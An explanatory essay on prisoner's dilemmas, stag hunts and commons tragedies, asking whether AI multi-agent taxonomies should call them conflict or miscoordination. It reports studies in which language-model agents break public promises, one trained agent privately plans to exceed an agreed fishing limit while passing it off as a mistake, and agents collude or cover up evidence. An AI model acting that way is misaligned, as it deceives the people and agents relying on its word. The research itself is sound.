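# Social dilemmas and commons tragedies: miscoordination or conflict?

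## Prisoner's dilemmas, commons and coordination games

In a social dilemma, individual incentives or fears lead people away from an outcome they would all prefer. Fishing fleets that work the same stock face one, and so do two states that keep arming because neither dares to stop first. The two standard models are the prisoner's dilemma, a two-person game that dates from 1950, and the tragedy of the commons, a story about herdsmen who ruin the pasture they share.

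Researchers who study the risks of interactions among many AI systems have recently borrowed both models, but they disagree about what kind of failure the models describe. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classifies the depletion of a common resource under conflict, whereas *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) describes miscoordination as harm analogous to a tragedy of the commons. In everyday speech, people in conflict want different things, while people who miscoordinate want the same thing but fail to achieve it. Which label fits depends a good deal on which game the parties are in.

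### Three two-person games

A game consists of players, the choices open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of choices. Payoffs below run from 3 (best) to 0 (worst). A higher number means only that the player prefers that outcome, but when probabilities are involved, the size of the gaps between payoffs also matters. In each cell, the first number goes to the player who picks the row and the second to the player who picks the column.

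The prisoner's dilemma began as an experiment in early 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play a game of this form a hundred times in a row (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Prisoner's Dilemma*). Albert Tucker later added the story about prisoners to make the idea easier for an audience of psychologists. Two suspects sit in separate rooms. Each can keep quiet, which counts as cooperating with the other suspect, or confess, which counts as defecting. If only one confesses, that suspect goes free (a payoff of 3, the temptation) and the quiet one serves a long sentence (0, the sucker's payoff). If both keep quiet, both serve a short sentence (2, the reward). If both confess, both serve a sentence of medium length (1, the punishment).

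| Prisoner's dilemma | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other suspect keeps quiet, confessing brings 3 rather than 2. If he confesses, it brings 1 rather than 0. Confessing, or defecting, is therefore dominant, meaning it is better whatever the other does. So two sensible suspects both confess and get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by keeping quiet.

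A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no one gains by changing only his own choice. Mutual defection is an equilibrium because a suspect who switches to silence drops from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not, because either suspect could defect and go from 2 to 3. An outcome is Pareto-inefficient when another feasible outcome is better for someone and worse for no one. Mutual defection is inefficient because mutual cooperation is better for both suspects. The outcomes where only one suspect defects are efficient, though they look unfair, because any change that helps the man with 0 takes something from the man with 3. Mutual defection is therefore both the only equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma and its only inefficient outcome.

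Swapping the 3s and the 2s in that table produces a stag hunt. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, traces the game to a passage in Rousseau about men hunting a deer. They catch it only if everyone stays at his post, but any of them could catch a passing hare alone.

| Stag hunt | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Hunt hare** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The stag hunt has two equilibria, because each man does best by hunting whatever the other hunts. If both hunt stag, each gets his highest possible payoff, so the equilibrium in which both hunt hare is Pareto-inefficient. A man who expects the other to hunt stag has no reason to desert, but hunting stag is risky because he gets nothing if he does it alone.

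With these payoffs, hunting stag is the better choice when the other hunter is more than 50% likely to do the same. Skyrms uses payoffs that require more trust: 3 for hunting hare whatever the other hunter does, 4 for each hunter if both hunt stag, and 0 for hunting stag alone. The chance must then be above 75%, so a hunter who thinks it is 50% will hunt hare.

Textbooks call the third game the battle of the sexes. *Most Prisoner’s Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, calls it the Schelling pub game. Alice and Bob want to spend the evening together. Alice prefers a pub called the Xavier and Bob prefers the Yggdrasil, but each would rather be together at the other's preferred pub than alone at their own.

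| Schelling pub game | Bob goes to the Xavier | Bob goes to the Yggdrasil |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice goes to the Xavier** | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **Alice goes to the Yggdrasil** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Meeting at either pub is an equilibrium, and it is efficient because no change would suit both friends. But they may fail to meet. If they cannot talk beforehand, there is a third equilibrium in which each chooses at random, with Alice going to the Xavier three times in four and Bob to the Yggdrasil three times in four. They then meet on only three evenings in eight and average 1.5 each, which is less than either would get by always meeting at the other's preferred pub. Talking beforehand does not settle everything, because they still prefer different pubs.

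All of this describes a single encounter. When the same people meet repeatedly, they can reward and punish each other for past conduct, which changes their incentives.

### One pasture, three games

A commons is a resource that many people can use, where each person's use leaves less for the others. *The Drama of the Commons* (Dietz, Dolšak and colleagues) gives the examples of an ocean fishery, a forest and the atmosphere as a dump for greenhouse gases. In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin (1968) used an older example, a shared pasture, to argue about overpopulation. He took it from an 1833 pamphlet by William Forster Lloyd. Hardin reasoned that each herdsman gets the whole gain from adding an animal (about +1) but bears only a fraction of the harm from overgrazing (a fraction of −1), so they all keep adding animals until the grass is gone. He proposed "mutual coercion mutually agreed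 upon" as the remedy.

That arithmetic contains a mistake. If an animal brings in exactly 1 and does exactly 1 of damage, then four herders who each add one all break even, and there is no tragedy. Dawes (1980), in *Social Dilemmas*, noticed this in a footnote and corrected it by requiring the damage to exceed the gain. His example is a pasture that feeds ten bulls to 1,000 pounds each but eleven to only 900. The herdsman who brings the eleventh bull owns 1,800 pounds of cattle instead of 1,000, while the herd's total weight falls from 10,000 pounds to 9,900.

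**Pasture (a).** Four herders share a pasture. An extra animal earns its owner 4 but does 6 worth of damage to the pasture, which the four share equally at 1.5 each. The owner gains 2.5 overall and the other three lose 4.5 between them, so the group loses 2. The table shows one herder's result, depending on how many of the other three add an animal.

| Others who add an animal | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
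| **He restrains** | 0 | −1.5 | −3 | −4.5 |
| **He adds an animal** | 2.5 | 1 | −0.5 | −2 |

In every column, a herder does 2.5 better by adding an animal than by holding back. All four therefore add one, and each ends up with −2 instead of the 0 they would have had if all four had held back. This is a four-player prisoner's dilemma, and it is the situation Hardin described in his pasture example.

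Suppose an animal earns its owner *b* and does damage *c*, which *n* herders share equally. Adding the animal benefits the owner when *b* is greater than *c/n* and hurts the group when *b* is less than *c*. The herders therefore face a dilemma when *b* is between *c/n* and *c*, which in this example means between 1.5 and 6. More herders widen this range. With a hundred herders, the owner would bear only 0.06 of the damage, while a sole owner of the whole pasture would bear all 6 and leave the animal at home.

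Talk alone does little for these herders. Even if all four sincerely agree to hold back, each still gains 2.5 by breaking the agreement, whether or not he expects the others to keep it.

In pasture (b), the grass is so thin that any overgrazing ruins it. If all four herders restrain themselves, each gets 5. If at least one overgrazes, each herder who overgrazed gets 2 and each who held back gets 0.

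| | Other three all restrain | At least one other overgrazes |
|---|---|---|
| **He restrains** | 5 | 0 |
| **He overgrazes** | 2 | 2 |

If a herder expects all the others to show restraint, he does best to do the same, getting 5 rather than the 2 he would get by overgrazing. If he expects even one of them to overgraze, he does best to overgraze too, getting 2 rather than 0. Universal restraint and universal overgrazing are therefore both equilibria, while outcomes in which only some herders overgraze are not, which makes this a four-person stag hunt. A herder in this game overgrazes only because he doubts that all the others will show restraint, not out of greed.

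However, the more herders there are, the more confident each must be that the others will hold back. If each of the other three holds back independently with probability *p*, restraint is worth 5*p*³ on average, which exceeds 2 only when *p* is above about 74 per cent. With two herders the threshold would be 40 per cent, and with a thousand it would be 99.9 per cent. Skyrms finds the same worry in David Hume, who thought that two neighbours could easily agree to drain a meadow they held in common but that a thousand could never manage it.

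**Pasture (c).** Two equally good meadows each have enough grass for two herds. The four herders sell their milk together and split the money evenly. Each herder earns 3 if two herds go to each meadow, 1 if three go to the same meadow, and nothing if all four do. Because the herders always earn the same amount, they rank the outcomes identically, which makes this a common-interest game. Six arrangements put two herds on each meadow. All six are equilibria, and no herder prefers one to another.

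Even so, the herders can fail at this pure coordination game. If four herders each toss a coin, they will split evenly only three times in eight. But talking the evening before is enough to fix this, and once they have settled on an arrangement, none of them has any reason to depart from it or to check on the others.

If one of the meadows is better and each man keeps his own milk, the men have a reason to quarrel. They still need to spread out, but each would now like to be on the good grass, so their problem becomes more like Alice and Bob's. Real commons pose this problem too. *The Nature of Common-Pool Resource Problems*, by Gardner, Ostrom and Walker, applies both prisoner's dilemmas and coordination games to shared resources. It also discusses a fishery in which some spots were far better than others, and fighting over the good ones pushed up the cost of catching fish. The fishermen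 worked out rules for who fished where. Deciding this is an assignment problem, which has a considerably different mathematical structure from a prisoner's dilemma.

The word "commons" describes a setting in which people share something they can use up. It does not specify whether they face temptation, mistrust or only a need to coordinate who goes where. Hardin's argument is sound for pasture (a), but it does not apply to every shared pasture.

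*Governing the Commons* (Ostrom, 1990) disputed a related inference from the tragedy, that only an all-powerful state or private property can prevent it. Ostrom argued that users can sometimes govern a commons themselves if they solve three puzzles: who supplies the rules, how users make credible promises to obey them, and who monitors compliance. *From Tragedy to Win-win* (Bruns, 2018) reports that field research has often found users doing so.

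### Narrow and wide definitions

Is pasture (b) a social dilemma at all? Writers on the subject have answered both ways, because two definitions are in circulation.

The narrow one is Dawes's. A social dilemma, for him, has two properties: each person gets more by defecting than by cooperating no matter what the others do, and yet all are better off if all cooperate than if all defect. One of his cases comes from Eugene, Oregon, where officials asked residents to cycle or walk during pollution alerts. Any one resident did better to drive, since his own exhaust made no noticeable difference and the cyclist had to breathe everyone else's, but all of them would have breathed easier had all left their cars at home. The definition has a technical merit too. It compares each person's payoffs only with his own other payoffs, so nobody has to weigh one resident's convenience against another's lungs.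 (To say that the herders in pasture (a) lose 2 as a group, one does have to add up gains and losses across people, which is harmless with money and awkward with lungs.)

The sociologists Michael Macy and Andreas Flache published the wide definition in 2002. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, adopted it for a research agenda on failures of cooperation between advanced AI systems. The definition covers symmetric two-person games and uses the four payoffs from the prisoner's dilemma: temptation (*T*), reward (*R*), punishment (*P*) and the sucker's payoff (*S*). Mutual cooperation must beat mutual defection (*R* > *P*), cooperating alone (*R* > *S*), and an even chance of exploiting the other player or being exploited (2*R* > *T* + *S*). There must also be a reason to defect, which means that greed, fear or both must be positive. Greed is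 the amount by which temptation exceeds reward (*T* − *R*), and fear is the amount by which punishment exceeds the sucker's payoff (*P* − *S*).

"Greed" and "fear" here refer to differences between payoffs. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity*, a study of cooperation among organisations, uses the terms strictly in this sense, not for feelings.

That last "or" adds two games that Dawes leaves out, the stag hunt and Chicken. In Chicken, two drivers speed toward each other, and each can swerve (cooperate) or keep going (defect). A driver does best by keeping going while the other swerves, and worst if neither swerves and they crash.

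| Game | *T* | *R* | *P* | *S* | Greed (*T* − *R*) | Fear (*P* − *S*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Stag hunt | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Chicken | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The prisoner's dilemma involves both fear and greed, the stag hunt only fear, and Chicken only greed. Defection is not dominant in the stag hunt or in Chicken, where a driver who knows that the other will not swerve should swerve himself. Chicken does not quite fit even the wide definition, because twice the payoff for mutual cooperation (2) equals the sum of the payoffs when only one player defects (3 and 1), which makes the third condition a tie. Clifton's payoffs for Chicken also tie, yet he counts it as a social dilemma, so the condition is best read as "no worse than".

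The Schelling pub game is not a social dilemma, whichever move counts as cooperation. Each friend can either insist on their own favourite pub or give in. If giving in counts as cooperation, mutual cooperation sends each friend alone to the other's favourite, and each gets 0, which is worse than the 1 each gets from mutual defection. If insisting counts as cooperation, a friend gets more by cooperating alone (3) than when both cooperate (1).

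Bruns models a commons with each of the three games in the table and links each game to a different difficulty. In the prisoner's dilemma people have to overcome temptation, and in the stag hunt they have to find grounds for trust. In Chicken they risk either disaster or a lasting arrangement in which one side always yields. Tests of AI systems now use the same games. Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 2,009 high-stakes scenarios with structures such as these and found that 15 frontier models chose the socially beneficial action only 62 per cent of the time. This pooled figure does not show how many of the failures came from greed and how many from fear.

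The same split appears in the pastures if we treat a herder's three neighbours as one opponent. In pasture (a), greed and fear are both 2.5. In pasture (b), fear is 2 and greed is −3, since a herder who overgrazes while the rest hold back gets 3 less than if he had held back too. Dawes's definition covers only pasture (a), while the wide definition covers both. Two people can therefore agree on every number above and still disagree about whether "social dilemmas" are coordination problems, because one is picturing pasture (a) and the other pasture (b).

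## The view that social dilemmas are conflicts of interest

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of AI agents by the agents' objectives. A failure to cooperate is miscoordination if the agents have the same objective, and conflict if their objectives differ but overlap. (A third category, collusion, covers agents that cooperate when they ought to compete, such as pricing programs that keep petrol expensive.) They class social dilemmas as conflict, and there is a good case for doing so.

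### Same goals and different goals

Miscoordination in the strict sense requires agents to have identical preferences, as when two teammates win a prize together or not at all. Two agents who each want a prize that only one can win have symmetric preferences, but they disagree about who should get it. People seldom have identical preferences, since even teammates may each want to score the winning point. Software agents can have them more easily, because one owner can give many agents exactly the same goal.

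Such agents can still fail, as Hammond and colleagues showed in a driving experiment. They trained one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 on American conventions, where drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian conventions, where they pull over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations. Copies without this training failed in 2 of 40.

On this view, conflict is any Pareto-inefficient outcome of a mixed-motive game. This includes wars and lawsuits, but also the depletion of a shared natural resource. Two suspects who both confess in the prisoner's dilemma fit the definition, since that outcome is inefficient and each of them does best when the other does worst. A more modern example is an AI assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. The user gains a little freedom, but if everyone's assistant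 does the same, nobody can find a table.

The idea of grading situations by how far interests agree is much older than AI agents. The economist Thomas Schelling stressed in 1960 that almost all decisions involving several people mix common and conflicting interests, according to the background paper for his 2005 Nobel Prize. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) arranges games on a scale, from those where whatever raises one player's payoff also raises the others' to those where one player's gain is always another's loss. Social dilemmas belong in the "broad middle" of mixed motives between these two ends.

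That middle is very broad. Counting only differences in how players rank the outcomes, there are 144 distinct games with two players and two choices each, and the vast majority contain some common interest. A rough way to place the games from the previous section is to take each of the six possible pairs of the four outcomes and ask whether both players prefer the same outcome in the pair.

| Game | Pairs on which the players agree |
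|---|---|
| Any common-interest game | 6 of 6 |
| Schelling pub game | 5 of 6 |
| Stag hunt | 3 of 6 |
| Chicken | 3 of 6 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 of 6 |

The two suspects agree only that 2 each is better than 1 each. If any of these games counts as a conflict of interest, theirs does.

### What a promise is worth

Agents with identical goals can coordinate easily if one announces what it will do and the rest act accordingly. The herders of pasture (c), who split their milk money evenly, need only put two herds on each meadow. If the first says he is going north, the second can join him while the other two go south, and each earns 3. If the first had lied and gone south too, that meadow would have held three herds, and everyone, including him, would have earned 1. Hammond and colleagues point out that the leader has no incentive to lie and the followers have none to deviate.

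If one suspect promises to keep quiet, confessing is still dominant, so he gains 1 by breaking the promise, whatever the other does. The other suspect also does best to confess, even if he is certain that the promise is sincere.

Dafoe and colleagues conclude that no amount of communication would help the two suspects, but a conditional commitment would. If one suspect could bind himself to keep quiet if and only if the other did, the other would be choosing between 2 and 1, and would keep quiet.

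Farrell and Rabin (1996) break the argument into two tests in *Cheap Talk*, an article on what costless, non-binding messages can achieve. A message is self-committing if the speaker, once believed, wants to carry it out. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants it to be believed only when it is true. The suspect's promise fails both tests. His partner's silence is worth 2 more to him whether he stays quiet (2 rather than 0) or not (3 rather than 1), so he would make the same promise whether or not he meant it.

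*Social Priors* (2026) gives an example of a conflict of interest in a simulated fishery. An agent trained to be antisocial caught 30 tons in the first month, while four others caught 10 each. When challenged, it agreed to a limit of 10 tons but privately planned to take 12 the next month, an excess small enough to pass for a mistake.

Agents without such training also break their word, and how often depends heavily on the game. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had groups of five agents plan privately, announce publicly and then act, for ten rounds. One game was the Diner's Dilemma, a many-person prisoner's dilemma in which friends split a restaurant bill equally. Everyone gets 3 if all order the cheap dish and 2 if all order the expensive one, but a lone diner who orders the expensive dish gets 6.8. Another was Weakest Link, which resembles a many-person stag hunt.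 Effort reduces an agent's own payoff, and the reward depends on the lowest effort anyone makes. GPT-5.2 broke its word 96.7 per cent of the time in the Diner's Dilemma and 15.3 per cent in Weakest Link, where Claude Opus 4.6 never broke its word.

Honesty is not the same as cooperation, though. In the Diner's Dilemma, groups of Llama-4-Maverick agents broke their word even more often than GPT-5.2 did, but they announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one, so they earned nearly the full 3. When Claude and GPT agents dined together, they began by promising the cheap dish and ordering the expensive one. By the fourth round they were announcing the expensive dish and ordering it. They were now telling the truth but still got 2 each, as one would expect if the obstacle is the payoffs and not a lack of information. The pattern across all six games is less clear, since Llama broke the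 fewest promises in a fishing game modelled on the tragedy of the commons.

Some evidence points against this view. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) let pairs of small language models exchange one-sentence messages before each round of a repeated game. Mutual cooperation rose by 26 to 30 percentage points across four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. But the four also included Harmony, in which cooperating is best whatever the other player does, so the messages cannot have worked there by overcoming an incentive to defect. Without messages, many of these models switched back and forth between their two options from round to round, and the messages seem to have made their choices more stable.

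Models sometimes keep promises they would gain by breaking, which is a more awkward finding for the argument. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assigned public announcements to nine models in one-shot games and recorded whether the models kept to them. Models broke their word 72.9 per cent of the time when they could gain by it without harming the group, and 38.4 per cent of the time when their gain would harm the group. A purely selfish agent would have broken its word every time in both cases. The argument therefore describes what the payoffs reward, and actual agents may behave less selfishly.

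### Whether more capable agents do better

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to shrink as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another, but they warn that conflict may get worse. The pastures show why this might happen. In pasture (c), herders who choose their meadows by tossing coins earn about 1.6 on average, and herders who can talk earn 3. In pasture (a), a herder still gains 2.5 by adding an animal, however well the herders communicate. If the herders there also become skilled enough to manage two extra animals each instead of one, each gains 5 by adding them. When all four do so, each ends up with −4 instead of −2.

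In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) likewise worry that competent AI assistants acting rationally for their users can produce poor results for everyone in a social dilemma.

This is a hedged forecast. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that AI systems might also settle conflicts, for instance by mediating or by monitoring agreements, and that agents may still miscoordinate when they have no time to talk. The evidence so far is indirect. In Weakest Link, the share of announcements that GPT-5.2 broke fell from 57 to 11 per cent over ten rounds. That is encouraging, but it shows agents adapting to one game as they play it and doesn't show that newer models do better than older ones.

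There is also some reason to doubt that ability alone makes models less cooperative. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that models play competitive games similarly, but their cooperation rates differ by up to a factor of 48. The company that trained a model explained more of this variation than the model's size, reasoning ability or generation did. Greater skill may raise the stakes of a dilemma, as in the pasture, but training seems to strongly influence how a model uses that skill.

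### Where the definition strains

In a footnote, Hammond and colleagues concede that others often use "conflict" more narrowly. The broader and narrower definitions differ little for the prisoner's dilemma but a lot for the other games. In a stag hunt, if one man hunts stag and the other hunts hare, each would rather be the one with the hare, so the players rank the outcomes differently and the game is mixed-motive. By the broader definition, two men who both hunt hare are therefore in conflict, even though each would gladly have hunted stag with the other.

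The Schelling pub game gives odder results. If Alice and Bob choose at random in the proportions given earlier, they miss each other on five evenings in eight, and all of those evenings count as conflicts. These include the one evening in sixteen when each goes to the other's favourite pub, even though each seems to be deferring to the other.

Successful exploitation does not count as conflict under this definition. When one suspect confesses and the other keeps quiet, the outcome is efficient, however lopsided. Conflict here means waste that everyone could have avoided, whether or not anyone meant harm or was treated unfairly.

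A more serious problem is that the argument about announcements classifies some games differently from the definition. The table applies the two tests to a promise to cooperate or, in the games about where to go, to an announced destination.

| Game | Once believed, does the speaker want to keep his word? | Does he want to be believed only if he means it? |
|---|---|---|
| Common-interest game | Yes | Yes |
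| Schelling pub game | Yes | Yes |
| Stag hunt | Yes | No |
| Prisoner's dilemma | No | No |

If a hunter promises to hunt stag and the other believes him, he gets 3 by keeping his word and 2 by breaking it. But even if he plans to hunt hare, he wants the other to believe him, because he then gets 2 instead of 1. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that this makes the promise worthless. Farrell and Rabin found his argument forceful but suspected that talking would still do a good deal to help the hunters coordinate.

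In the pub game, a single announcement is fully credible. If Alice says she is going to the Xavier, Bob will go there, and she would only hurt herself by going elsewhere. But the announcements conflict if Bob has meanwhile said he is going to the Yggdrasil. In *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, Farrell (1987) analysed a game with similar payoffs, in which firms decide whether to enter a market with room for only one. He found that with even a small amount of conflict, talk could achieve partial coordination but never complete coordination. This supports drawing a border around common-interest games. However, Hammond and colleagues' border groups the stag hunt and the pub game with the prisoner's dilemma, the only one of these games in which a speaker has no reason to keep his word.

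The border between miscoordination and conflict is also not firm. They describe miscoordination as a failure among agents with "(approximately)" the same objectives, but do not say how similar the objectives must be. Their example is two self-driving cars on one road, which would lose far more in a crash than they could gain by overtaking.

A large commons shows why this matters. Suppose a hundred herders share a pasture, and an extra animal earns its owner 0.1 but does 6 worth of damage, or 0.06 to each herder. The owner gains 0.04, so everyone adds an animal, and each herder ends up with −5.9. Because all of them bear the same damage, no two herders' results ever differ by more than 0.1. That is so small compared with the 5.9 each stands to lose that their objectives are nearly identical. By that measure this is miscoordination, although a promise to hold back would help no more here than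 in the prisoner's dilemma. (The two-person prisoner's dilemma would not count as miscoordination by this measure, because the gap between betrayer and betrayed, which is 3 in the table used here, is always bigger than what each loses when both defect instead of cooperating, which is 1.) The loose wording would therefore classify as miscoordination some of the tragedies that Hammond and colleagues list under conflict. The strict definition avoids this problem because it requires identical preferences.

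Proponents of this view have a good reply to the complaint that they define "conflict" too broadly. The designer of a multi-agent system seldom knows the payoffs but may well know whom the agents work for. If one owner has given all the agents the same goal, the designer can trust their announcements. If they serve different owners, the designer cannot, because a liar wants to be believed in a stag hunt as well as in a prisoner's dilemma. Sorting situations by the agents' incentives can therefore show the designer when not to assume honesty, even before it is clear which game the agents are playing.

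An agent that assumes too much can earn far less than the others. When Shi and colleagues put one Llama agent among four GPT agents in the Diner's Dilemma, it behaved as if their announcements were commitments and earned 0.82 a round against their 2.37. Among four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 against 2.62. The gaps were much smaller in Weakest Link.

But assuming too little can also do harm. If two designers each expect the worst of any agent with a different owner, both will build agents that hunt hare, and each agent will get 1 when both could have had 3. Neither agent is tempted to cheat, and the hunt fails only because each expects the other to desert.

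## The view that social dilemmas are coordination failures

When two hunters both settle for hare instead of hunting a stag together, their interests don't conflict, so it is natural to say that they failed to coordinate. Several writers on AI risk say the same of herders who ruin a shared pasture. Bisconti and colleagues use Hammond and colleagues' three labels, miscoordination, conflict and collusion, but distinguish the first two differently. In their taxonomy, agents miscoordinate when each follows a policy that is rational for itself but the combined result is harmful, as in a tragedy of the commons. They reserve "conflict" for exchanges that turn adversarial, in which agents with slightly different goals come to suspect hostility and start to retaliate.

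Hammond and colleagues ask whether the agents want different things, while Bisconti and colleagues ask whether the agents treat one another as enemies. The herders of pasture (a) want different things, since each would like to be the only one with an extra animal, but they are not hostile to one another.

Some of the same researchers later studied AI agents that share an energy reserve. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci et al., 2026) defines a coordination failure as an avoidable harm that results from independent choices under conditions that permit a sustainable outcome. Pasture (a) fits this definition, since all four herders could have held back.

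### Harm without hostility

All the herders rank universal restraint above universal overgrazing, and these are the two outcomes that matter most. The two suspects in the prisoner's dilemma agree on how to rank only one of the six pairs of outcomes, but a defender of this view can reply that the count gives equal weight to outcomes where only one suspect confesses, which two sensible suspects never reach. This reply only partly answers the objection, because those outcomes are the reason both confess. Each is tempted by the payoff of 3 for confessing alone and afraid of the 0 for staying silent alone.

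Herders also don't aim to harm each other. If extra animals did no damage, a herder would still add one, and would gain 4 instead of 2.5. But a man who poisons his rival's cattle to raise the price of his own would gain nothing if the poison were harmless. Calling both cases conflict obscures whether the harm is intended or a side effect.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues add that the fault lies in the cumulative effect of many actions, not in any one of them. That is true of some commons. Suppose a pasture can support two extra animals without harm, but a third ruins it and costs each of the four herders 10. If three herders each add an animal, no one can say which animal did the damage. In pasture (a), however, the first extra animal does more damage than it earns, even if nobody else adds one.

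A practical argument for this view is that someone who expects conflict will look for quarrels, and the herders may not quarrel at all. Bisconti and colleagues suggest watching for swings in tone and alternating dominance as signs of conflict, and for individual scores that rise while the group's result falls as a sign of miscoordination. Whether that last sign appears depends on what the agents measure. If each herder in pasture (a) counts only what his extra animal earns, he records a gain of 4 while the group loses 8. If he also counts his share of the damage, the sign doesn't appear, because his own result falls from 0 to −2 along with the group's.

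### How the usage spread

The broad use of "coordination" is older than today's AI agents. Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) uses the name of an ancient god for whatever makes people wreck things they all value. It lists fourteen traps, among them the prisoner's dilemma, arms races and fish farmers who pollute the lake they share. In *Moloch Hasn't Won*, the blogger Zvi summarises them all as bad equilibria.

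Alexander also imagines a country where everyone gives himself electric shocks for eight hours a day, because the citizens must kill anyone who refuses or who fails to help with the killing. If they all stopped at once, nobody would have a reason to start again. By contrast, each of the two suspects would still gain by confessing.

Alexander attributes both to a lack of coordination, which is consistent with how he uses the word. He counts governments, guilds and religions as ways of coordinating, and he thinks governments work through agreements and a means of enforcing them. Zvi's summary is similar, in that the fish farmers fail to coordinate on filters because they cannot punish those who don't use them. But if "coordination" includes punishment, every social dilemma that punishment could solve is a coordination failure by definition, and we can't learn anything about the incentives from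 the label.

*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018), an early classification of failures among several AI systems, defines coordination failure as a clash between agents whose goals are potentially compatible. Its main example is a contest for a fixed resource that agents divide in proportion to their bids. If two labs each bid 1, each gets half. If both bid 2, each still gets half but has less money left to make use of it. Manheim also mentions the overuse of public goods under this heading.

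He classifies overfishing, however, as "accidental steering", in which several agents together change a system in a way that at least one of them did not foresee. Each fleet sees only its local stock, and the combined catch passes the threshold at which the fish population collapses. He still calls this a type of coordination failure. He separates accidental steering and coordination failure from three adversarial categories, in which one agent exploits, deceives or hijacks another.

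Manheim can call it that because his formula for such a threshold gives every agent the same score. If the total catch is at or below the threshold, each agent scores a constant plus the total catch. If it is above the threshold, each scores the constant minus the total catch. With a constant of 20 and a threshold of 10, four fleets that take 2 each all score 28, and four that take 3 each all score 8. This is a common-interest game, and the fleets fail only because they cannot see one another's catch. If they could, they would stop at 10. Manheim concedes that real fleets are usually selfish, which he says makes matters worse. Even if they could see one another's catch, fleets that keep what they catch would have to settle how to divide the 10. The herders of pasture (a) can know everything about one another and still add their animals.

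### Taxonomies built from teams

The habit also comes from the kind of system that researchers have studied. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, examined transcripts from frameworks in which several language-model agents work on one task. In one of them, ChatDev, the agents play the staff of a software company. The researchers counted a run as a failure if the team did not achieve the intended objective, and they sorted the problems into 14 failure modes. In the paper's April 2025 version, 42 per cent of the problems were specification issues, 37 per cent misalignment between agents and 21 per cent poor checking of the result.

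Misalignment here includes ignoring a colleague's input or failing to ask for clarification. None of the 14 modes covers agents whose interests diverge, so anyone who applies the list to herders will have to classify the ruined pasture as poor teamwork. The omission makes sense for a team with a single user, and Cemri and colleagues do not claim that their list is complete.

Later work has stretched the findings further. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) attributes most failures of such systems to "coordination defects". It gives a figure of 79 per cent for specification and coordination issues together, which matches the sum of the 42 and 37 per cent figures. But the specification issues include an agent disobeying its instructions or repeating a step, which it could do with no other agent present.

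A team taxonomy leaves out some of what can go wrong when agents work for different people. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) studied more than 2,500 runs in which each agent served its own person or organisation, with interests that ranged from shared to opposed. Cemri and colleagues list "information withholding" as a failure mode, but for an agent negotiating on a buyer's behalf, hiding the highest price the buyer would pay is part of the job. Shekkizhar and colleagues therefore judge each agent by whether it served its own side within the rules, and their 20 failure modes include collusion and following orders to cover up evidence.

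Researchers who classify these problems use overlapping terms for different things. Bisconti and colleagues, for example, have a separate category called "coordination failure" for agents in complementary roles, such as a planner and a verifier, whose understandings of the task diverge.

| | Teammates whose plans clash | Overuse of a shared resource | Hostile exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hammond and colleagues** | Miscoordination | Conflict | Conflict |
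| **Bisconti and colleagues** | Coordination failure | Miscoordination | Conflict escalation |
| **Manheim** | Coordination failure | Accidental steering or coordination failure | Adversarial modes |
| **Cemri and colleagues** | Inter-agent misalignment | No category | No category |

### The strict sense in economics

Economists use the term "coordination failure" more narrowly. In *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models*, Cooper and John (1988) use it to mean being stuck at an inefficient equilibrium when a better equilibrium exists. They wanted to explain how an economy can stay in a slump when everyone would gain from more activity. In one model they discuss, people produce goods only if they expect to find someone to trade with. If few people produce, trading partners are scarce, so others have little reason to produce and output stays low. High output would also sustain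 itself, because trading partners would be easy to find.

The one-shot prisoner's dilemma fails this test because it has only one equilibrium.

Cooper and John separate two features of a game that the loose usage runs together. A spillover is an effect of one person's action on another's payoff. Strategic complementarity means that when others do more of something, it pays each person to do more of it too. They prove that spillovers are enough to make an equilibrium inefficient, but that a game needs complementarity to have several symmetric equilibria, in which everyone acts alike. (The proofs are for choices that vary smoothly, such as effort, but the same reasoning works for a yes-or-no choice.)

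Pasture (a) has spillovers, because every extra animal harms the neighbours. It has no complementarity, because a herder gains just as much from adding an animal however many others do it. In pasture (b), a herder has a reason to hold back when others do, so there are two equilibria.

| Outcome | Avoidable joint loss (loose sense) | Worse of several equilibria (strict sense) |
|---|---|---|
| Both suspects confess | Yes | No |
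| All four add an animal in pasture (a) | Yes | No |
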